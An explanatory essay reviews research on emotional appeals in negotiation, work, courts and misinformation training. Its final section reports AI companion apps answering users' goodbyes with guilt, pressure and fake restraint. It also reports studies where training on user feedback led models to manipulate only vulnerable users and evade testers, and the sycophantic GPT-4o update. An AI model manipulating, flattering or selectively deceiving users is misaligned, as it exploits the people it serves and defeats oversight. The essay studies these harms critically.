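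Disappointment works through guilt, so it should win more when it concerns the person rather than the offer. Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues found this in *Disappointed in You, Angry About Your Offer* (2011), and they also found that anger won more when it concerned the offer.

In later work, Lelieveld and colleagues examined how power changes these effects. A powerful person's anger frightened people into offering more, while a weak person's anger made them angry in return. Disappointment made people feel guilty and raised their offers whether the disappointed person was powerful or weak. For an employee asking for a pay rise or a tenant asking for repairs, disappointment may therefore be a safer appeal than anger. But disappointment reveals weakness, and a negotiator who feels no guilt towards the other side, perhaps because the two belong to rival groups, may take advantage of that weakness.

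Whether sadness works depends even more on the listener's goodwill. In *Weep and Get More* (2015), Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues studied face-to-face negotiations in which one person expressed sadness. Sadness helped that person claim more when the listener had a reason to be concerned, for instance because the sad person seemed to have little power, the two expected to meet again, or they saw their relationship as collaborative. Without such a reason, sadness helped little.

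### Faked anger

In the first two experiments from 2004, students believed they were seeing a buyer's private feelings. Real negotiators usually see only what the other side chooses to show, and anyone who knows that anger wins concessions has a reason to fake it.

In the remaining experiment, 77 students saw both the buyer's private feelings and the messages that the buyer knowingly sent them. They conceded more to a buyer who was privately angry but sent happy messages than to one who was privately happy but sent angry messages, or to buyers whose messages matched their feelings. The students seem to have used the private anger to judge how much the buyer needed, and the happy messages gave them no reason to resist. But few negotiators could arrange this on purpose, because the other side has to learn about the anger by accident.

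Faking anger can backfire when it looks fake. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013), Stéphane Côté, Ivana Hideg and van Kleef used actors who either put on an angry face or made themselves feel angry first. People who faced the faked anger made higher demands than people who faced no emotion, partly because they trusted the other person less. Real anger lowered demands. So people can respond to the difference between real and faked anger, at least when they can see a face, but a typed message gives them far fewer cues.

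*An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* (2023) reports three studies, two online and one face to face, in which negotiators who faked anger felt guilty, thought less of themselves and were less satisfied with the negotiation as a whole. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom (2019) found that negotiators who had used anger felt guilty and less trusted, and that these feelings influenced how they carried out the agreement. If they try to make amends at that stage, they may give back some of what they gained. Guilt probably limits how often people fake anger, but it might not limit an AI negotiator.

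### Anger and status at work

A negotiator who faces anger has to decide right away what to offer, but a manager who sees an employee get angry may not act on it until months later, when choosing whom to promote. The manager is then judging the employee's character, and could take the anger as a sign of strength or of poor self-control.

In *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation* (2001), Larissa Tiedens argued that people treat anger as a sign of strength. People who watched President Bill Clinton respond angrily to questions about the Monica Lewinsky scandal supported him more than people who watched him respond sadly. Tiedens got a similar result with a politician the participants did not know. In another experiment, participants watched an interview with a job candidate who described something that had gone wrong at work. They gave him a more senior position and a higher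 salary if he said it had made him angry rather than sad. They also saw him as more competent when he said he had been angry, which helped to explain the difference.

Tiedens also studied a real company, where employees whose colleagues rated them as angrier tended to receive more status. But people who are already gaining status may feel freer to show anger, so this correlation does not establish that anger raises status.

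Most of these comparisons were between anger and sadness, so we can't tell from them whether an angry employee does better than a calm one. Wang and colleagues compared anger with no emotion and found that people who expressed anger seemed somewhat less able (g = −0.36, from eight comparisons with 1,562 people). Both results could be correct if sadness makes a person seem even less competent than anger does. In that case, Tiedens's findings would not give an employee who can stay calm a reason to choose anger.

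Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann added women to the comparison in *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?* (2008). They showed 69 people a similar job interview in which the candidate was either a man or a woman. On average, participants thought the angry man should earn almost $38,000, the angry woman about $23,500, and the sad man and sad woman about $30,000 each. In a later experiment, participants gave less status to women who expressed anger than to women who did not, whether they were chief executives or trainees.

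Participants also tended to think that the man was angry because of what had happened, and that the woman was an angry person or out of control. When the candidate gave an external reason for the anger, such as a colleague's dishonesty, the gap between men and women disappeared. Similarly, in the experiment with the angry holdout juror, anger persuaded people only when the juror had a man's name.

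However, in *Anger at Work* (2024), Roni Porat and Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported experiments in which neither male nor female employees gained status when they were angry. Attitudes towards anger in offices may have changed since 2001, or the original effect may have been smaller than it seemed.

Experiments by Daphna Motro and colleagues on race and gender also gave mixed results. In one experiment with 302 people, anger lowered the performance ratings of white men the most, from 3.80 to 3.15, according to figures reported by Wang and colleagues. The drops for white women, Black women and Black men were small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, with 253 people, the largest drop was for a Black woman, from 5.36 to 3.84. Motro and colleagues argue in *Race and Reactions to Women's Expressions of Anger at Work* (2022) that a stereotype of Black women as angry leads observers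 to blame the woman's character for her anger instead of the situation. This could plausibly explain the large drop, but it does not explain why the experiment with 302 people found only a small drop for Black women.

### Crying and passion

As with anger, people may attribute tears at work to the situation or to the person. For *How Observers Assess Women Who Cry in Professional Work Contexts* (2018), Kimberly Elsbach and Beth Bechky interviewed people who had seen a woman cry at work and found that they had firm ideas about when crying was acceptable. They were usually sympathetic if the woman had suffered a loss such as a death in the family, as long as she did not cry for long or often. If she cried in a meeting or over criticism in a performance review, they were more likely to call her weak, unprofessional or even manipulative.

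Interviews can show how people explain what they saw, but they are not good evidence of how much the tears affected anyone's career. People who already thought badly of a colleague may have found her tears manipulative for that reason. The interviews were also only about women. In *The Meaning of Tears* (2013), Agneta Fischer, Alice Eagly and Suzanne Oosterwijk compared reactions to men and women who cried, and found that at work a tearful man seemed more emotional and less competent than a tearful woman. Women may face these judgements more often because they may cry at work more often, but men who cry do not seem to be judged less harshly.

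People who have cried at work can still influence how others explain it. *Managing Perceptions of Distress at Work* (Elizabeth Baily Wolf and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments in which participants read about or watched people who had become visibly distressed at work. People who attributed their distress to passion for the work seemed more competent than those who attributed it to being emotional or gave no explanation. Participants were also more likely to hire the people who cited passion or to choose them as partners for a task. Citing passion worked equally well for men and women.

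Saying "I'm passionate about this" gives an observer a flattering explanation for tears that would otherwise look like a failure of self-control, but no new facts about the work. Negotiators do something similar when they direct anger at an offer. In both cases, the emotion does less harm if the observer attributes it to something outside the person's character, but that attribution may be wrong. Someone who cried from exhaustion can claim passion as easily as someone who cares deeply about the project. If the excuse became common, employers would have good reason to stop believing it.

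The experiments on status, tears and passion also share a weakness. Participants usually judge a stranger from a short description or video, and the outburst is almost all they know about that person. A manager who has worked with somebody for five years has much more evidence, so one outburst may matter far less. But colleagues can also remember an outburst and talk about it for years, which a short experiment can't capture.

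### Angry leaders

Leaders have the kind of power that makes anger effective in negotiation, and their subordinates often cannot walk away. But leaders need more than a single concession, and a team that obeys an angry manager may later hide its mistakes.

Showing anger mostly harms how people see a leader. In Yun's experiment, which Wang and colleagues include, the average leadership rating was 4.92 for a leader who showed no emotion and 3.89 for an intensely angry one. A leader who kept the anger under control did no better, at 3.55. In Shao's experiment, subordinates in Australia and China reported more negative emotion when their leader was angry.

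A disliked leader may still get better work out of people. Wang and colleagues found only three comparisons of how anger and happiness affected work or study, and their combined result was compatible with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from basketball. For *Leadership in the Locker Room* (2019), Barry Staw, Katherine DeCelles and Peter de Goey collected 304 half-time speeches by the coaches of 23 high school and college teams. Teams tended to play better in the second half after a more unpleasant speech, but the harshest speeches were followed by worse play. Coaches choose when to lose their temper, though, and may do it most when they think the team can improve. Unlike most people with an angry boss, players also know exactly what the coach is angry about and get the result within the hour.

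## Can people resist an emotional appeal?

Most of the judges, jurors and negotiators in these experiments had no help in resisting emotion. Psychologists have tested ways to help people before an appeal, through warnings or training, during it, through ways of handling a feeling as it arises, and afterwards, as when a judge tells jurors to ignore something they have heard. But they have more often measured how people feel, or whether they recognise an appeal when asked, than whether they decide better.

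### Warnings and training

The best-known training is "inoculation", which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation so that they can resist stronger manipulation later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested a 90-second video about emotionally manipulative language. The video warns viewers about manipulation, explains the technique and gives humorous examples. Viewers then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and others with similar content in neutral wording.

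People who had seen the video were better than a control group at telling the two kinds of post apart. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.49), so a randomly chosen viewer would do better than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 64% of the time. Cohen's d is almost the same measure as Hedges' g. When the researchers repeated the experiment a year later, the effect was 0.67. The video had a smaller effect on people's choices about which posts they would share (0.21, then 0.34 in the repeat).

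The researchers also ran the video as an advertisement on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers which technique a headline used. Viewers were right more often than people who had not seen the video, but by at most 2.5 percentage points (Cohen's h = 0.05). The researchers had decided in advance that an effect would have to be at least twice that large to interest them.

In both settings, a question prompted people to look for manipulation, but people scrolling through social media get no such prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the same video or an unrelated one partway through, and then continued liking and sharing posts as they normally would. When the feed contained real tweets,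 the video made almost no difference to how people treated the emotional ones. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed mixed emotional language with other manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained just those posts and their neutral counterparts, and the effect was small (d = 0.16).

The result for real tweets is limited evidence against the video, because the researchers measured how emotional the tweets were rather than how manipulative. Someone who has learned to spot manipulation has no reason to stop sharing a moving post about a real disaster. But the mixed feed contained clear examples of emotional manipulation, and people shared them even though they had just watched a video about it.

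The effect of training also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 participants for about a month. Texts and videos, including the one about emotional language, could still have an effect after a month, while an online game lost its effect sooner. The effect of a text that prepared people for misinformation about climate science fell from 0.74 immediately after reading to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. How long the effect of training lasted depended mainly on how much of it people remembered. Reading the text a second time improved their memory of it but did not make them more motivated to resist.

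A more serious worry is that training only makes people suspicious of everything. Suppose somebody sees 100 manipulative posts and 100 honest ones, and flags 60 of the manipulative posts and 20 of the honest ones. After training, they flag 80 manipulative posts. If they still flag 20 honest posts, they have become better at telling the two apart, but if they now flag 40, they may only have become quicker to flag anything. *Signal detection theory* separates the two possibilities with a measure of discrimination called d′. It uses a function, z, that converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

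d′ = z(share of manipulative posts flagged) − z(share of honest posts flagged)

Before training, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. For the person who now flags 80 and 20, it rises to 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. For the person who flags 80 and 40, it is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, the same as before training.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true from false or only makes them more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two analyses which concluded that it only made people more sceptical. Much of the dispute concerns *Bad News*, a game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading some themselves. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a general shift in people's answers can look like an improvement if the true and false test items were not equally believable to begin with. *Re-examining the bad news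 game* (2025) reports that Indian participants were no better at telling true headlines from fake ones after playing, though they were not clearly more suspicious either.

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable information from misinformation. But two of the researchers had helped develop the videos, and a preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people found no such improvement from inoculation. It is therefore unclear whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. Even if it teaches them to tell the difference, they don't seem to use the skill much unless asked.

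### Reinterpreting a feeling or hiding it

Once an appeal has begun, people can try *reappraisal*, reinterpreting what they see so that it arouses a different feeling, or *suppression*, hiding their reaction. The psychologist James Gross compared the two in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (1998). He showed people a film of an arm amputation, asking some to watch with detached, technical interest and others to hide their reactions. Both groups looked less disgusted than people who simply watched, but only the group told to watch with detachment felt less disgusted. Suppression also increased some physical signs of arousal.

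In later experiments conducted with Jane Richards, people who hid their feelings also remembered less of what they had seen and heard. So a juror who hides their reaction to a gruesome photograph may be as disgusted as everyone else and take in less of the testimony.

*Dealing With Feeling* (2012), by Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran, combined 306 comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. Reappraisal and similar methods had a small to medium effect (d = 0.36), while trying not to feel the emotion at all had no reliable effect (d = −0.04). If a judge tells jurors to put their feelings aside without explaining how, they may well try not to feel them at all.

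Most of these studies measured feelings rather than decisions, but reappraisal can change judgements too. Eran Halperin and colleagues (2013) taught reappraisal to a small group of Israelis shortly before the Palestinians applied for United Nations membership. A week after the training, they supported conciliatory policies more than an untrained group did, and the difference remained five months later. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged better, because some anger in a conflict is a response to real wrongs.

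### Does careful thought help?

Careful thinkers can be easier to sway in a negotiation than people who settle on an answer early. In *The interpersonal effects of emotions in negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead studied the *need for cognitive closure*, the desire to have a definite answer and stop considering the question. Participants with a strong need for closure conceded about as much to an angry opponent as to a happy one. Those with a weak need for closure, who are more willing to keep thinking, conceded more to the angry opponent.

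So the people who seemed to resist the anger had probably just not considered what it meant. The others treated it as a clue to the lowest offer the opponent would accept, and adjusted their demands. In a further experiment on time pressure, the opponent's emotion affected only the negotiators who had enough time to think about it. This is stronger evidence that the effect depended on thinking, because researchers can assign time pressure at random, while people with different needs for closure may differ in other ways.

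Ignoring anger protects a negotiator if the opponent is bluffing, but it may lose the deal if the opponent really is about to walk away. Careful thinkers can make the opposite mistake by drawing a sensible conclusion from faked anger, unless they also ask whether it is real.

Thinking carefully should help more when a feeling has nothing to do with the decision, but even then a little more thought may not help. In an experiment by Dolores Albarracín and Tarcan Kumkale, cited by Pryor (2016) in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, irrelevant feelings had the most influence on whether people were persuaded when they had either the ability or the motivation to think carefully, but not both. One explanation is that people have to think a little to use a feeling as evidence, and somewhat more to realise that they shouldn't. If so, a mild reminder to pay attention could increase the influence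 of an irrelevant feeling.

### Instructions to disregard

Courts rely heavily on correction after the fact. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of these instructions, with 8,474 participants. The evidence still shifted verdicts in the direction it supported. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why it was excluded.

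Whether people disregard evidence when told to depends on the reason they are given. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a murder case with a secretly recorded confession. The jurors ignored the recording when the judge excluded it for being barely audible, but it still influenced them when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. A barely audible recording proves little, so jurors who ignore it are weighing the evidence properly. But a confession may well be true even if the police recorded it illegally, so a juror who wants the right verdict has a reason to use it.

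Judges have trouble following such instructions too. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that sitting judges were influenced by an alleged rape victim's sexual history even after ruling it inadmissible. They did better at ignoring what a search had found when deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds to search.

Emotional material may be especially hard to disregard. Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan (1997) found that mock jurors judged a defendant more harshly when the judge told them to ignore emotional information about his past than when they were free to use it. Perhaps jurors who try not to think about something have to keep checking whether they are thinking about it. *Effects of Limiting Instructions about Emotional Evidence Depend on Need for Cognition* (Matsuo and Itoh, 2017) found that the effect of such instructions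 depends on how much people enjoy thinking.

Few studies have directly tested instructions about sympathy, so nobody knows how well jurors can follow the one the Supreme Court approved in *California v. Brown*. It may make them warier of open appeals. The trial consultant Ken Broda-Bahm writes in The Jury Expert, a journal about trial advocacy, that courts tell jurors to distrust emotion so often that jurors take an obvious emotional appeal as a sign of a weak case. He advises lawyers to let jurors see a client's suffering for themselves instead of describing it. This is a practitioner's opinion, but if he is right, warnings against sympathy may encourage lawyers to make appeals that are harder to recognise.

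### Delay, accountability and discussion

Emotions usually fade, so waiting before deciding may help people resist them, but not dependably. Economists have tested this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither person gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that fewer than 20% of people accepted a low offer at once, but 60–80% did after a delay of about ten minutes. An earlier experiment by Ronald Bosman and colleagues (2001) found that waiting for an hour had no effect.

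The delay also has to come before the first decision. Eduardo Andrade and Dan Ariely (2009) made some participants angry with a film clip and then gave them an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. The angry participants rejected it more often than those in a good mood. When they played again after the anger had faded, they tended to act as they had the first time. People apparently look to their past choices to work out what they want, and forget that a passing mood produced those choices.

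Another remedy is accountability. For *Sober Second Thought* (1998), Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock showed people a film clip of a bully beating up a boy, and then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. The clip made people more punitive, but much less so if they expected to explain their judgements to an expert afterwards. These people felt just as angry as the others, but they seem to have paid more attention to the facts and given their anger less weight.

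Not all accountability helps. In a review published the following year, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people learn about it before they decide, don't know what the audience thinks and expect the audience to examine how they reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants may go along with it. An elected judge is accountable to voters, but when those voters are furious about a crime, that accountability gives the judge a reason to give in to their anger.

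Group discussion can magnify a bias in a close case, but it seems to help jurors ignore evidence they should disregard. Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer (1994) found that mock juries that deliberated followed an instruction to disregard testimony better than jurors who decided alone. A single juror who remembers the instruction can stop the others from discussing the testimony. Jurors have a harder time policing a feeling, because it can influence someone's vote without being mentioned.

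### Deciding like a judge

A professional role might protect people by reminding them what kind of reasons should count. Pryor tested this by asking ordinary people to imagine that they were federal judges, who should be faithful to the law and not swayed by partisan interests, public opinion or fear of criticism. In one experiment, about 185 people read about a group that had left bottles of water in the desert near the Mexican border. Some read that the group was building a border fence, and others that it was helping migrants. People's views on immigration strongly predicted which group they would excuse when they just gave their opinion, but made little difference when they imagined being judges. However, the difference between the opinion-givers and the imaginary judges was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

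A later experiment with 74 law students had a much clearer result. They considered government nominees who planned to fund only oil and gas research, though 84% of the students preferred wind and solar power. Of the students who imagined being politicians, 88% voted to block the nominees, but only 9% of those who imagined being judges did, because the legal arguments strongly supported the appointments. The students may partly have been acting as they thought a politician or judge should, but real judges presumably do some of that too.

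However, a preference for solar power is not an emotional reaction, and people are usually aware of it. In another experiment, with 426 people, Pryor tried to create a feeling they would not notice. Before reading about the same nominees, some participants had to type a number printed on a bleak black-and-white photograph of smoke rising from an oil refinery. The task looked like a routine attention check. Among participants in the politician's role with average views on energy, the photograph reduced the estimated chance of deciding in favour of oil and gas from 20% to 13%. As before, imagining being a judge made people's policy preferences matter less, but it did not detectably protect them against the photograph's influence.

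This would make sense if a role helps people set aside only the influences they know about. But the photograph may have reminded people of pollution instead of putting them in a bad mood, and a cheerful photograph had no effect. The experiment could also have missed partial protection.

Only three of the 426 participants had a law degree, and real training may do more than a few lines of instructions. Pryor's border case came from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015), in which the identity of the group influenced members of the public but not judges or lawyers. But among the specialist judges who ruled on the dying accountant, only the Canadians seemed unaffected by sympathy. Pryor also found that Supreme Court justices were more likely to vote for a side if its oral argument drew more laughter than the other side's. Perhaps the laughter put them in a good mood, or perhaps people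 laugh more readily with a lawyer who is already winning.

Judges also have to give written reasons, which might force them to notice that a feeling is influencing their decision. But the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal never mentioned in their reasons the defendant who had apparently influenced them. One of Pryor's experiments suggests how this can happen. The longest explanations came from politically knowledgeable participants in the judge's role who had decided against the stronger legal argument. A long explanation may mean that someone had to work hard to justify the answer they wanted.

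### Predicting one's own reaction

People who expect to stay calm have little reason to ask for a delay or a second opinion, so it matters how well they can predict their own reactions. In The Jury Expert, Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould describe an experiment in which they gave 67 students 15 tedious sums, or asked them to imagine doing them, and offered $5 for ten or more correct answers. Some students could cheat by pressing the space bar, which revealed the answer because of a supposed software fault. Others only predicted how often they would press it, and a control group had no chance to cheat.

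Students who predicted their behaviour expected to cheat on 4.82 of the 15 sums, but those who had the chance cheated on 0.96. They also sweated more and had stronger heart contractions than either of the other groups, and these differences statistically accounted for much of the gap between prediction and behaviour. The researchers concluded that people predict badly because imagining a situation does not make them feel what they would feel in it.

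The experiment was small and did not ask anyone to predict a feeling. The researchers acknowledge that students might also have cheated more than they predicted if the reward had been $100. Still, American judges often ask prospective jurors whether they can stay fair despite upsetting evidence, and the jurors answer in a calm courtroom before they have seen any of it.

### Removing only the irrelevant influence

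Resisting emotion does not always improve judgement. People who think judges should set feelings aside still want them to understand how badly a victim was hurt, and people who think feelings are useful do not want a juror's bad mood to lengthen a sentence. Both groups need methods that reduce the influence of irrelevant feelings without reducing that of relevant ones. Most experiments cannot identify such methods because they include only appeals that people ought to ignore, so a method that left people indifferent to everything would appear completely successful.

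A better experiment would also vary something relevant. Suppose jurors add two years to a sentence if the defendant is unlikeable and four years if the victim's injuries are permanent. A method that makes jurors less responsive to everything might halve both increases. A selective method would eliminate the first and leave the second at four years.

Small and colleagues taught some of their participants about the identifiable victim effect, and the lesson seems to have numbed their sympathy. It reduced the average gift to Rokia, the identified victim, from $2.83 to $1.36, while the average gift from people who read the statistics hardly changed. Donors became more consistent only because they gave less to Rokia. The original effect has replicated badly, so these figures are better as an illustration than as evidence.

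Reappraisal can also numb people. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argue in *Escaping Affect* (2011) that people regulate their emotions to avoid being overwhelmed when many victims need help. In their experiments, people who were good at regulating emotion felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one. Delay probably has the same drawback, since it cools justified anger too, and someone who angrily rejects an insulting offer in the ultimatum game may be right to do so.

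Identifying where a feeling came from is a more selective way to resist its influence. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté made people anxious about something unrelated to the decision they faced. The anxiety made people who were poor at understanding emotions take fewer risks, but telling them where it came from removed this effect. The reminder that a ruling would apply to a whole class of arrestees may have worked similarly, by directing judges' attention to what the legal question was about.

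This approach works only if the irrelevant feeling has a separate source that somebody can point out. A juror who learns that their anger came from that morning's traffic can discount it. But in a case like *Payne*, any anger came from the same testimony from which jurors learned about the harm, so even if they knew its source, they would not know how much of it to discount.

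## Companion apps and assistants that play on users' feelings

Leaving is the simplest way to resist an emotional appeal, but some companion apps make their appeal just as the user tries to leave. When a user says goodbye, the app can reply while the user is still there to read it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied these replies. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving, and they did so more often after long conversations.

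### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the users. In each conversation it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people checked 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in total, for emotional manipulation.

They found it in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which is designed for mental health and well-being, never did it, and including its replies would lower the overall rate to 31%. Some press reports, such as Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged*, gave the rate as 43%, but the newest version of the paper gives 37.4%.

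The replies used six tactics. The researchers then tried five of them on people, with the results in the last column.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people sent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
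| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

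In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers chose at random how Jessie answered, using replies they had collected from the apps. Participants could stop there or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain farewell did. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14-fold, comes from the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The effect on time was about sixfold, but people who read the hint still stayed less than a minute and a half longer on average, 98 seconds instead of 16.

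### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic. One participant, for example, asked "Are you threatening me?" after Jessie grabbed their arm. Anger did not explain the extra time, perhaps because people stayed just long enough to object.

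Guilt did not explain the results, even when Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user. In negotiations, though, disappointment wins concessions by making the other side feel guilty. The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may feel much guiltier about leaving it. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

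A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a plain farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both. It raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left their expected enjoyment at about 57. But the curiosity ratings accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages per person, and the hint had added more than three in the first experiment. Much of the hint's effect may come from the ordinary rules of conversation, since "I want to say one more thing" invites the question "what is it?" and "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. To find out how much the manipulation adds, researchers would have to compare the hint with a friendly reply that also invites an answer but puts no pressure on the user.

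Politeness also seems to keep people talking, even when they know they are talking to a machine. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person, whose chatbot had pretended to grab their arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

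In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the grabbed arm. It was 43 after the hint about one more thing, no higher than after the neutral reply. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently did not mind it enough to want to leave the app.

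Recognising the tactic may still help. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, adds that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. This supports the sceptical view that people discount an appeal once they recognise it as manipulative.

The audit cannot show how often real users get these replies. Each simulated user was new to the app and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the apps might treat regular users differently. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous lover may grab the user's arm because that fits the role, and a user who chose that character may enjoy the scene.

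Participants in the experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiments did not test Jessie's tactic on people who really wanted to go to bed or get back to work. Participants also met the tactic only once, whereas someone who hears "one more thing" every evening may learn that it is rarely worth staying for.

### How training can produce such behaviour

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers asked for these replies or training produced them, as a form of social reward hacking. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Language models have learned from many human goodbyes, some of them clingy, so a new model will occasionally write "You're leaving already?" by chance. Training that rewards approval or longer conversations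 could then make such replies common.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

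Suppose 2 users in 100 are vulnerable and would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged a reckless plan, while the other 98 would give a thumbs-down. A model that treated everyone alike would learn not to encourage such plans, but one that can tell users apart can encourage only those 2 and please all 100. Testers can also easily miss this behaviour, since someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

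Something similar, though much milder, seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

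OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

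The episode shows that a chatbot can come to play on people's feelings even when its developer does not want it to. The exact cause is less certain, because OpenAI has not published a test that removed only the thumbs-up reward. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

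Short-term feedback can mislead developers even when users rate a chatbot honestly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave 2,028 British adults a chatbot to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm by strengthening or weakening a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations would miss this decline.

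Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek relationships had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The rise is consistent with developers training on first impressions, though some may have wanted warmer chatbots anyway.

### Loneliness and dependence

Companion apps seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. Temporary relief also appeared in a week-long study.

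In another study the review describes, texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students who did not. These benefits are a reason not to judge companion apps by their worst replies, particularly for people who have no one else to talk to.

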